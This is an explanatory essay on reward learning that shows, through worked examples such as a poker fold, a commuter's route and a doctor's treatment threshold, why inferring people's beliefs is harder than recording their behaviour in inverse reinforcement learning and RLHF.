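# Learning what people want when no reward is given: why beliefs are harder to obtain than behaviour

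## What a reward is and how it is learned from people

Reward learning is the part of machine learning concerned with inferring what people want from what they choose, rate, demonstrate or say. Engineers use it when they want a system to do a task well but nobody can write a formula for doing it well. Economists were estimating preferences from choices in the 1970s, machine-learning researchers took up the problem around 2000, and reward learning is now a routine step in training language models. A difficulty throughout this work is that what people do depends on both what they want and what they believe, and their behaviour is usually much easier to record than their beliefs.

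### When the reward comes with the task

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program or a robot) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, or how likely it is to take each action. The reward function assigns a number to each outcome, or to each action in a state, according to how good it is. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The state is the room temperature, the two actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off above it. The thermostat begins by switching the heater at random and, over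 many episodes, gradually learns something like that rule.

Actions have consequences that arrive later and depend partly on chance, so the agent aims at expected total reward. To compute it for a policy, take each course of events the policy could lead to, add up the rewards along it, and average the totals, weighting each by its probability. Most formulations also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the quantity to maximise is the expected value of

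r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81.

Chess is the standard example of a known reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the reward as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A policy that wins 50% of its games, draws 30% and loses 20% therefore has an expected total reward of 0.3, ignoring discounting. By playing against themselves to increase this expected reward, programs have become far better at chess than any human, without anyone having to find out what a chess player wants.

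In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out that it is unclear what reward function would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg, since the function has to work from the robot's sensors. A reward of one point for each object removed from the table would also reward the robot for sweeping the plates onto the floor or throwing out a half-written letter. Adding terms to the function would rule out those two outcomes, but other bad outcomes would still be possible.

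A method that starts from a predefined reward assumes that more reward is better for the person, and that the reward is defined for every outcome the agent might reach, including ones the designer never imagined. Both assumptions hold in chess but not in most practical work. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that games have scores, while answering emails or running a business does not come with a reward function. Substitute measures tend to fail when a system optimises them. Their example is the BLEU score, a common but poor measure of translation quality, which yields degenerate output when optimised directly.

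Language models fit the same pattern. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the state as the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the new state as the old text with that token added. This specifies everything except the reward. A checker can supply the reward for some mathematics and programming tasks, and developers now train on such verifiable rewards as well. But when the reward depends on whether a summary is good or advice is helpful, they have to get it from people.

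*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts two cultures. Engineers usually take the objective as given and ask how to compute the best policy for it, whereas economists try to recover people's preferences and beliefs from data. When no reward function is given, engineers face the same inference problem as economists.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

The older of the two main approaches is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour by looking for one that would make the behaviour sensible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for optimal behaviour. Each demonstration then constrains the true reward function, because what the person did must score at least as high under it as anything else they could have done. For example, if a person walks around a rug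 on the way to the door, we can rule out every reward function that gives a bonus for crossing the rug.

Driving shows why it is useful to learn a reward from behaviour. Drivers trade off speed, comfort, distance from other cars and other things. They would struggle to say how much weight they give each one, but can easily drive while a computer records it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features, which reduces the problem to finding the weights. On a much larger scale, Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, learned route preferences from recorded trips and reported a 16–24% improvement in route quality worldwide. Rawat and Rust report that the model had 360 million parameters and learned from 110 million trips how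 travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

IRL requires someone who can do the task at least passably. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip for a simulated robot whose body is nothing like a human's, but most people would recognise a good backflip. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this ability to recognise good behaviour. People called raters compare an AI's outputs, a reward function is fitted to their comparisons, and the AI is trained on that function.

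Christiano and colleagues set up the version that later work built on, in which three processes run at the same time. The agent acts in its environment and tries to maximise its current estimate of the reward. The system picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, one to two seconds long, and a rater marks which is better, or that they are equal, or that she cannot compare them. The system also trains a neural network to estimate the reward from all the comparisons so far. Raters took three to five seconds per pair. The experiments with human raters needed between half an hour and five hours of their time, with about an hour being enough for the backflip. The raters judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and the learned reward function scored the rest.

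For language models, raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt instead of clips. Developers first train the model to follow instructions, then fit a reward model to the raters' choices, then train the language model to score well on it. According to Lambert, the reward model for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, was trained on 33,000 prompts. The whole approach relies on an assumption stated by Leike and colleagues that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. This seems right for backflips but is less obvious for a long piece of software.

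In both approaches the reward is inferred, and the system then maximises it as if it had been given, so any errors in the inference become part of the system's goal.

### From choices back to values

To get from a choice to a reward, the learner needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's rewards and beliefs produce their behaviour. Assuming that people always pick the best option is too strict, since a single slip would contradict the true reward. The usual model lets people err, and makes them err less often when more is at stake: the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(value / noise). For two options A and B,

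P(A) = exp(value of A / noise) / [exp(value of A / noise) + exp(value of B / noise)]

Suppose a rater compares two summaries of an article. Summary A is worth 2 to her, summary B is worth 1, and the noise is 1. She picks A with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 73%. Halving the noise raises that to 88%, and doubling it lowers it to 62%.

Learning runs the calculation backwards, from choices to values. If raters choose A 73 times in 100, the best-fitting value gap is ln(73/27), which is just under 1. The choices reveal only the size of the gap relative to the noise, since values of 102 and 101 would produce the same 73%, and so would a gap of 2 with noise of 2. This relative gap is said to be identified, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine its value, while the overall level of the values is not identified. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, in that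 the odds depend on the difference between two players' ratings and a rating means nothing by itself.

The formula implies that raters almost never get an easy case wrong, but real raters sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore adjusted it by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which lowers the 73% above to about 71% and caps the probability at 95% for even the most lopsided comparison.

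The same formula covers demonstrations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats a demonstration as a choice from every path the person could have taken, so only the denominator changes. This makes demonstrations more informative in some respects. Comparing two clips that both end at the door reveals nothing about whether the person cares about reaching it, but a demonstration that ends there is informative because the alternatives include paths that end elsewhere. However, as the paper notes, nobody shows the demonstrator the list of alternatives, so the learner has to guess it and may guess wrong.

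The noise in the formula can be interpreted in at least two ways. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for a person who settles for an option that is, on average, close enough to the best. Economists, as Rawat and Rust explain, derive it by assuming that the person always picks the best option but that part of the reward is visible only to them, so their choices look random to an observer. A system serving the person should ignore the noise if it is error, as in the first derivation, but in the second it includes things the person wants. Choice frequencies alone aren't enough to determine which interpretation is right.

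The formula may also be wrong about people. A human model is misspecified when it differs from how the person chooses. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) point out in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that if the exponential model cannot explain what people do when researchers already know the reward, nobody can use it to recover the correct reward from behaviour.

### Where beliefs enter

So far, "value" in the formula has meant how much the person likes an option. But people rarely choose outcomes directly. They choose actions and have to guess what will follow, so their choices depend on expected value, which is how good each possible outcome would be multiplied by how likely the person thinks it is, added up over all the outcomes. A belief here is the probability a person gives to a fact or to a consequence of an action, whether or not that probability is correct.

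Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a human model along these lines, with the person's own probabilities inside the exponential. In one of their examples, a walker takes a roundabout route and ends up at a vegetarian café. She may have been avoiding a donut shop she finds hard to resist, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

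Some invented numbers show how much the belief matters. Suppose noodles are worth 10 to her, the café 6 and a locked door 0, and she has time for only one of the two places. If she thinks the noodle shop is 90% likely to be open, going there has an expected value of 9, and with noise of 1 she goes 95% of the time. If she thinks it is 50% likely, the expected value is 5 and she goes only 27% of the time, even though her tastes are the same.

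An observer who knows that the shop is closed, and assumes that she knows it too, would think the trip is worth 0 to her and the café 6. Under the model, the probability that she makes the trip is then about one in 400. The observer has to treat it as a chance error or infer that she likes long walks. More data does not help much, because her error is systematic. She will repeat the trip until she learns that the shop is closed, and each repetition will look like more evidence for the wrong explanation. Evans and colleagues warn that treating systematic departures from the optimum as unstructured error risks mistaken conclusions about preferences. Their algorithm infers beliefs and preferences together, but it often finds several explanations that fit, as expected from the proofs that behaviour alone does not determine the reward.

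Researchers commonly avoid this problem by assuming what economists call rational expectations, meaning that people's probabilities match the true ones. They can then estimate the beliefs from the world and solve for the reward. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. Knowing the reward may likewise make it possible to recover the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that recovered servers' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. This was possible because the reward was hardly in doubt (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it) and because the researchers put some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take.

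Comparisons have the same problem, but it is harder to see. A rater who chooses between two answers to a medical question picks the one she thinks is true. If she is mistaken, the reward model learns to score the false answer higher, and no one can tell from the data whether she made a mistake or preferred a false answer.

### What leaves a record

Ordinary use produces data about people's actions. The Google Maps data records trips people were making anyway. Jeon and colleagues speak of people leaking information about what they want. Someone who pushes a robot's arm away, or switches the robot off in a panic, reveals something about their preferences, and so does whoever lined up the shoes by the front door. Software companies can log how long a user stays on a page, when they close the tab and whether they ask a chatbot the same question twice. Lambert lists these signals and warns that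 developers may use them without examining how they interact with the setting they come from.

Data on people's behaviour can be expensive to collect. Lambert estimates that good comparison data from paid raters can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. But chatbot companies also collect comparisons from ordinary users by showing two answers and recording which one the user picks, or by putting a thumbs-up button under a reply.

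Logs like these don't contain probabilities. A trip record shows which roads a driver took, but not how bad she thought the traffic was on the road she avoided. To learn that, a researcher has to ask her, preferably before she finds out whether she was right. Getting a person to report a belief or a preference, through a question, a payment scheme or both, is called elicitation. The driver may never have put a number on her belief, and she may have reasons to distort her answer, so experimenters have designed payments that reward honest reports. To match 110 million trips with the beliefs behind them, Google would have had to interrupt drivers before each turn to ask how long they expected every available road to take.

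## A poker hand: why one action fits many beliefs and rewards

Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of Texas hold'em. Alice has four tens, which lose only if Bob holds the two cards that would give him a straight flush. Bob has played the whole hand with great confidence and has just raised. Alice has no money left to raise, so she can either call, in which case they compare cards, or fold and let him take the pot. She folds.

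The example comes from Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, who credits it to Xavier O'Rourke. The obvious explanation is that Alice wants money and thinks Bob has the straight flush. Or she may care more about taking Bob home than about the money, and may think he will be more receptive later in the evening if he wins.

### Two reasons to fold

Suppose that calling wins Alice 100 if Bob is bluffing and costs her 50 if he is not. Folding counts as 0, since whatever she has already put into the pot is gone. If p is the probability she gives to a bluff, a call earns her on average

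100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

This is positive when p is above 1/3, so if she wants money, 1/3 is her decision threshold, the probability above which she acts. If she wants Bob to win, we can take her reward to be the money she loses. A call is then worth 50 − 150p to her, so she calls when p is below 1/3.

| What Alice wants | Her probability that Bob is bluffing | Value of a call to her | What she does |
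|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 90% | +85 | Calls |
| Money | 10% | −35 | Folds |
| Bob to win | 90% | −85 | Folds |
| Bob to win | 10% | +35 | Calls |

The fold rules out two of the four rows, but the two that remain contain opposite rewards and opposite beliefs.

Watching Alice play the same hand many times would not show which belief and reward she has. If she wants money and puts the chance of a bluff at 10%, she values a call at −35. Under the exponential formula for noisy choice, with noise of 20, she then calls about 15% of the time. If she instead wants Bob to win and puts the chance of a bluff at about 57%, she values a call the same way and calls just as often. For any p up to 2/3, a bluff probability of p combined with one reward produces exactly the same frequencies as a probability of 2/3 − p combined with the other.

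Suppose Alice folds because she thinks Bob is bluffing and wants him to win, but an AI assistant concludes that she wants money and fears the straight flush. The error is harmless if the assistant only copies her. But an assistant is usually useful because it knows something its user doesn't. If it calculates in the next such hand that Bob is 90% likely to be bluffing, it will treat her earlier fold as a mistake about the cards and call on her behalf. It will then probably beat Bob, which is what she was trying to avoid. Conversely, if Alice wants money and the assistant thinks she wants Bob to win, it will call when Bob probably has the better hand, and usually lose her 50.

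Armstrong considers some obvious remedies. We could look at how Alice played earlier in the evening, but even if she wants Bob, she may have played hard at first because she thought he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. We could ask her, but people have strong motives to mislead each other about poker strategy and sexual interest. We could give her more options, such as raising again, but her choice would then also depend on how she thinks Bob would respond to a raise and on further motives, such as a dislike of risk.

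Most people at a poker table want to win money, so an observer who guessed that Alice did would usually be right. But that guess relies on what the observer already knew about poker players, and her fold adds no evidence for it. The observer would learn much more from an honest answer about what she thought Bob held. If Alice said she was 90% sure that Bob was bluffing and then folded, it would be hard to argue that she was trying to win money.

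### Counting the unknowns

The hand involves a single choice and a single belief. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns for a person who moves among many states. Write |S| for the number of states and |A| for the number of actions. With unlimited data an observer can learn the person's policy, which contains |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, because in each state the probability of the last action follows from the others. The policy results from a discount factor, a reward function and a set of beliefs about what each action leads to, and together these contain

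1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

unknowns. With 10 states and 2 actions, the policy has 10 free numbers. On the other side there is 1 discount factor, 10 rewards and 200 beliefs, since for each of the 20 combinations of state and action the person has a probability for each of the ten states that could come next. So there are 211 unknowns and 10 numbers to determine them.

This count is rough. If ten probabilities add up to 1, nine of them determine the tenth, and the figure of 10 rewards is right only if the researcher already knows the reward of one action in every state. Correcting for both gives 201 unknowns. On either count, about nine in ten of the unknowns are beliefs, and the share rises with the number of states. With 100 states, Rawat and Rust's formula gives 100 rewards and 20,000 beliefs.

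As with raters' comparisons, the policy identifies only the differences in value between actions, relative to the noise. Each value includes the immediate reward and everything the person expects to follow. Separating what she likes from what she expects requires further assumptions. The same difficulty arises when raters compare AI outputs partly by predicting what the AI will do next.

### Rewards that agree until something changes

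Even if the observer knows all 200 beliefs, many reward functions still fit. For example, a commuter can drive to work over a bridge or through a tunnel, and arriving on time is worth 10 to her. The bridge gets her there on time 90% of the time and has a toll that costs her 2, so it is worth 9 − 2 = 7. The tunnel is free and gets her there on time half the time, so it is worth 5. With noise of 1, she takes the bridge on 88% of days.

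The same behaviour would result from another reward function, in which she doesn't care when she arrives but enjoys the bridge (worth 7) more than the tunnel (worth 5). Data from ordinary days can't distinguish the two, however much we collect. Suppose roadworks then cut the bridge's chance of an on-time arrival to 30%, and she hears about it. Under the first reward function, the bridge is now worth 1 and she takes it on about 2% of days, while under the second she still takes it on 88%.

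Rawat and Rust give the general form of such alternatives. Choose any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r by

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The amount that h adds when the person enters a state is subtracted again at the next step, so over a whole course of events the total changes only by an amount fixed by the starting state. Since none of her choices affect that amount, her behaviour stays the same. In the commuter's case, h is 10 for arriving on time and 0 otherwise, and we can ignore the discounting. The expected value of h depends on the probabilities in force when the observer collected the data. The second reward function therefore has the old 90% built into it, and becomes wrong when the roadworks start.

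At the extreme, a researcher can define the person's reward for each action as the logarithm of how often the person chooses it. This reward fits her behaviour perfectly, and describes someone who enjoys whatever she happens to do and never looks ahead.

Rawat and Rust apply the point to self-driving cars. A reward inferred from city driving may work well in the city and fail in the countryside, where traffic behaves differently. They also describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. An ant trained by a method that mixes rewards with the dynamics of the training environment then failed completely. A method designed to separate the two learned a reward from which the ant could develop a new crawling gait. The proof that this separation works requires that an action taken in a given state always has the same result, and that rewards depend only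 on the state. Neither is usually true of people.

Economists often deal with the problem by fixing the reward of one reference action in each state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the example of an outside option, for which a reward of zero may be reasonable. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction in which the reference action was to stop reading. If the assumed value is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, so checking the fit won't reveal the error. Some predictions don't depend on the assumed value, because they are the same under every reward function that matches the behaviour.

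### Whether simplicity can choose

So far the people in these examples have acted sensibly given their beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without assuming this. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including her reasoning, biases and false beliefs. They first show that for every possible reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. An assistant that sees only the behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever it does, under some reward function it falls short of the best outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

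Results of this kind normally lose their force once we prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person has a reward of zero for everything, and her planner produces her actual behaviour whatever her reward is.
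- Her reward is 1 for whatever she does in each state and 0 for anything else, and she greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation that reproduces the behaviour must contain enough information to compute the policy, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Each of the three absurd explanations is close to that minimum because it consists of the policy plus a few extra lines of code. Adding only a couple of minus signs to the true explanation can reverse the reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The result describes a person with the opposite goals who behaves identically.

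An assistant that adopted the first explanation would have no reason to do anything. If it adopted the second, it would copy the person, including her mistakes, and if it adopted the third, it would avoid doing whatever she would do. With the reversed reward, it would work against her. The same problem limits what we could learn from an honest report by Alice. If she reports a 90% chance of a bluff and folds, she might still want the money and reliably choose the worse option. Hardly anyone would believe that, but we reject it because of what we assume about people.

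In the last step of the argument, Armstrong and Mindermann argue but do not prove that the explanation a sensible person would give is more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to specify when people are biased and by how much. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would have to account for that difference and a huge number of others like it. Judgements about what counts as rational also vary between cultures and people, and even with the order of the questions.

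Observing someone's brain would not be enough to determine what they want either. Armstrong illustrates this with a machine whose program is fully known. It presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses a second button instead. Three descriptions fit this program: the machine wants to press the first button and the switch coerces it, it wants to press the second and the switch frees it, or the switch changes what it wants.

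One technical reservation about the proof is that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, so one could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's post, notes that the proof does not clearly carry over to the ways machine-learning researchers penalise complexity, though he finds it suggestive. Another objection is that people infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions" about what reasonable behaviour looks like, and that observation alone cannot supply them.

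Every working IRL method assumes some model of human behaviour, usually the exponential formula, instead of relying on simplicity alone. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that these methods fail, but it does mean that a good fit to behaviour is weak evidence that the inferred reward is right.

### When the human model is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2024) think it will never be realistic to build a human model with no errors, so *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies how much error the standard models can tolerate. The three models it covers are a person who always acts optimally, a person who follows the exponential formula, and a variant in which the person also gains something from acting unpredictably. For each model, it determines which reward functions the behaviour leaves open and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for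 how far a person can depart from the model before the inferred reward becomes faulty.

Some errors are harmless. If an observer of the poker hand assumes noise of 10 when it is really 20, he will underestimate by half how much Alice cares about money, but he will still infer correctly that she wants it. An error about her beliefs can be much worse. Suppose she wants money and thinks there is a 30% chance that Bob is bluffing. A call is worth −5 to her, and with noise of 20 she calls 44% of the time. The observer gets everything right except that he thinks her probability is 36%. At that probability a call would be worth +4 to someone who wants money, so he would expect her to call 55% of the time. To explain why she calls less often, he has to conclude that each unit of money is worth −1.25 to her, when it is really worth +1, and so that she wants to lose money.

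*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small error in the human model does not, in general, guarantee a small error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a true human policy arbitrarily close to the assumed one for which the squared error in the reward exceeds half the largest possible value. Under that policy, the demonstrated actions are even the most likely ones. But the proof alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. Real biases have no reason to match a dataset in this way, and Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

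Their more hopeful result concerns average error, and needs two assumptions. The first is that a single reward function best explains the person's behaviour once the correct human model is known. The second is that the behaviour responds to the reward in a regular way, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never cause her to switch to vanilla. Then

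expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed behaviour

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The constant c measures how strongly the log-probabilities of the person's choices curve as the reward changes, and it is small when her choices carry little information about the reward. The bound is linear in the divergence, so halving the divergence halves the largest error that the theorem allows.

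This guarantee is weak when c is small. In the poker example the divergence is only about 0.025, but c is about 0.01, because near the threshold Alice's choices barely depend on how much she cares about money. The bound therefore allows a squared error of about 5, and the actual squared error, (−1.25 − 1)², is also about 5. The theorem holds even though the observer infers the opposite of what Alice wants.

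Hong and colleagues also derive a version for people who are wrong about the consequences of their actions. The divergence is at most

2|A|R / (1 − γ)² × (the largest error in the person's beliefs)

where R is the largest possible reward, and the error in beliefs about an action is the sum of the errors in the probabilities of its possible outcomes. With two actions, R of 1 and γ of 0.9, the multiplier is 400, and with γ of 0.99 it is 40,000. A guarantee this loose says little about any particular person, although it does show that more accurate assumptions about her beliefs tighten the limit.

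Their experiments are more encouraging than the constants. In simulated grid worlds, a traveller had a 30% chance of moving in a direction she hadn't chosen, and the researchers made her underestimate that chance. The error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than the divergence in behaviour. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, which misleads a learner that assumes skilled play. The inferred location became steadily more accurate as the researchers changed the learner's model of the player from near-perfect play towards the way these people played.

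This test was favourable because the reward was a single number and the researchers built the accurate human model by imitating people whose goal they already knew. Skalse and Abate mention other research in which a wrong assumption about the options a person was choosing from led to catastrophic errors.

### Watching people in more than one situation

If different rewards predict different behaviour after a change, an observer could make that change to tell the rewards apart. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the learner choose the environments in which it watches a person. No experiment can distinguish rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states from rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, but treating them as the same loses nothing because they lead to the same choices in every environment. Better experiments can remove the other ambiguity.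 If the learner can set the consequences of every action freely, a small number of well-chosen environments is enough to recover everything else about the rewards. If it has to choose from a fixed list, picking the most informative environment at each step is close to the best strategy.

This can work in the poker example. If the cost of losing a call falls from 50 to 5, an Alice who wants money and puts the chance of a bluff at 10% gains 5.5 on average by calling, so she switches from folding to calling. An Alice who wants Bob to win and thinks he is bluffing still folds. But the comparison works only if her belief stays the same when the stakes change, and a much smaller raise will probably change a poker player's opinion of Bob's cards.

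Amin and Singh assume that the person acts optimally in each environment, which requires her to know how it works. The commuter might keep using the bridge during the roadworks because she loves the bridge or because she doesn't know about the roadworks. Each new environment gives the observer more behaviour to explain, but the person may also have false beliefs about that environment.

A person's choices can sometimes reveal more about her preferences while she is still learning. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe a choice between two actions that each yield an apple or a banana. If each fruit is equally likely under both actions, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, and her choices reveal nothing about her tastes. A beginner who takes the first action, gets an apple and then repeats the action reveals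 that she likes apples.

This works only if the observer knows that she is learning and sees what she sees. In a simulated grid world with 25 possible reward functions, Giles and Chan tested observers who mistook a learner for someone with fixed behaviour, or the reverse. After 181 demonstrations, these observers gave the true reward a probability barely above the 4% they started with. In most cases it was enough for the observer to recognise that the person was learning, even if the observer was wrong about some details of how she learned.

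### Assuming the beliefs, or fitting them too

Researchers most often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs are correct. In the example with 10 states and 2 actions, this removes all 200 unknown beliefs. If researchers also assume a discount factor and know the reward of one action in each state, only 10 rewards remain unknown, and the policy's 10 free numbers are exactly enough to determine them.

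The assumption is easy to miss because some methods learn directly from records of a situation, an action and the situation that followed, without specifying beliefs. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume people expected what the records show. In Alice's case, she would have to know the true chance that Bob was bluffing. Rawat and Rust also report field experiments in which models built on strong assumptions, and estimated only from an untreated group, accurately predicted how a treated group would change its behaviour. So the assumption can be close enough to the truth to be useful, and in some settings, such as the decisions of judges and doctors, researchers can check it against outcomes.

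A less restrictive approach estimates beliefs and rewards together. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the combination that maximises

(how well it predicts the person's actions) + λ × (how well her supposed beliefs predict what happened next)

If λ is very large, the person's beliefs must be nearly accurate wherever there is data, and if λ is zero, they can be anything that helps explain her actions. Wei and colleagues include the second term because without it, a learner cannot distinguish a person who values an outcome highly from one who is too optimistic about reaching it. Someone who walks across a frozen lake may badly want to reach the other side, or may think the ice is thicker than it is.

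λ represents how well informed the researcher thinks the person is, and the researcher cannot determine the right value from the person's actions alone. The method outperformed existing ones on simulated robots, especially with a large λ. Those comparisons measured how well the learned policies performed, not whether the estimated beliefs matched anyone's real ones.

### Starting from a known reward

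When the reward is known, researchers can infer beliefs from behaviour. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) did this in *More Than Irrational* for simulated users with poor memories. Each user sees an object in a maze and has to remember it to choose the matching exit. An assistant that knows the task uses the user's movements to estimate how quickly they forget and what they currently believe. It recovered the rate of forgetting in fewer than 100 steps. But the assistant already had the correct model of how the simulated users forget, except for the rate, and that model may not fit real users.

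The tennis study mentioned earlier, *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025), had real data and a fairly clear goal. It used records of whether leading players served to the receiver's left, right or body. Game theory predicts that a server should mix these directions unpredictably. It also predicts that if both players are doing their best, every serving strategy should give the same chance of winning the game, because the server would use a more successful strategy more often. Anderson and colleagues tested and rejected this prediction. They then calculated each server's best strategy and found that it would significantly raise the chance of winning for most of the elite players. GCER's *Spring/Summer 2021 Featured Research Profile* (2021), a summary from the researchers' own university, names Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic among the players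 who could improve.

Since the researchers assumed that winning was the only goal, they attributed the poor choices to mistaken beliefs. They also had to restrict the form of those beliefs, because knowing the reward still leaves too many unknowns. In the example with 10 states and 2 actions, a known reward removes only 10 of the 211 unknowns, and the 200 beliefs must still be inferred from the 10 numbers in the policy.

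The assumption about the goal can also be wrong. If a server enjoys hitting an ace for its own sake, or wants to avoid a tiring rally, this method will record the preference as a false belief about which serve is most likely to win. The risk is probably small for a professional with a title and prize money at stake. But an amateur playing with friends might give up a few points to hit the shots she likes, and a record of where she served would look the same as if she had misjudged her chances.

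## Judges and doctors: decisions that can be checked against outcomes

An emergency doctor who sends home a patient with chest pain is predicting that he is not having a heart attack, and hospital records may later show whether she was right. From many such records, an observer can estimate how likely a heart attack was for each kind of patient. Nobody watching the poker hand had a comparable estimate of what Alice should have believed about Bob's cards. If the doctor's own probabilities are close to these estimates, the observer can infer from her decisions how she weighs sending home a patient who is having a heart attack against keeping one who isn't.

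### The decision threshold

The doctor can treat a healthy patient, which is a false alarm, or send home a patient who is having a heart attack, which is a miss. Let a false alarm cost F and a miss cost M, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If she gives a heart attack probability p, treating has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and sending the patient home has an expected cost of pM. Treating is the cheaper option when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

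p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is her decision threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, she treats when p is above 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, so she will treat up to 99 healthy patients to catch one heart attack. Alice's threshold of 1/3 in the poker hand comes from the same formula, with F = 50 and M = 100.

Even correct decisions usually involve some loss, since a patient who needs a treatment may still suffer its side effects. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that this changes little. F becomes the extra loss from treating a healthy patient rather than sending him home, and M becomes the extra loss from sending a sick patient home rather than treating him. The four losses therefore reduce to a single number, the threshold, and an observer who knows the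 threshold and the doctor's probabilities can predict all her decisions.

### What uncertain decisions reveal

Inverse decision theory reverses this calculation, using a doctor's decisions to infer how bad she considers each kind of error. The observer calculates each patient's probability of a heart attack from the information the doctor had, sorts the patients by that probability, and looks for the point where she switches from sending patients home to treating them. If she treats everyone above 5% and nobody below it, she regards a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

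The method needs cases in which the right decision is unclear. Any doctor will treat a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and send home one who certainly isn't, whether her threshold is 1% or 60%. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller who may be carrying a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, but people will disagree about one who has some of the symptoms and no test result, depending on how they weigh public health against individual freedom. In this setting, uncertainty makes preferences easier to infer, and without it no amount of data is enough. Researchers had expected uncertainty to make preferences harder to infer.

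Laidlaw and Russell also calculate how many decisions the observer needs. To place the threshold within ε of its true value, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to see

ln(2/δ) / (dε)

decisions, where d measures how densely the cases cluster around the threshold. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, d is 1, and 369 decisions will locate the threshold to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the observer needs about 3,700. No other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

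The threshold can be found even if the doctor ignores some of the available information. In a hectic emergency room, she might look only at blood pressure and heart rate and ignore the rest of the chart. An observer who knows this can calculate each patient's probability from those two measurements and then find the threshold as before. An observer who knows only that she ignores something can still find the threshold under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions required grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Laidlaw and Russell consider ignored information a more realistic model of error than random noise, under which a doctor would occasionally send home a patient who was obviously having a heart attack.

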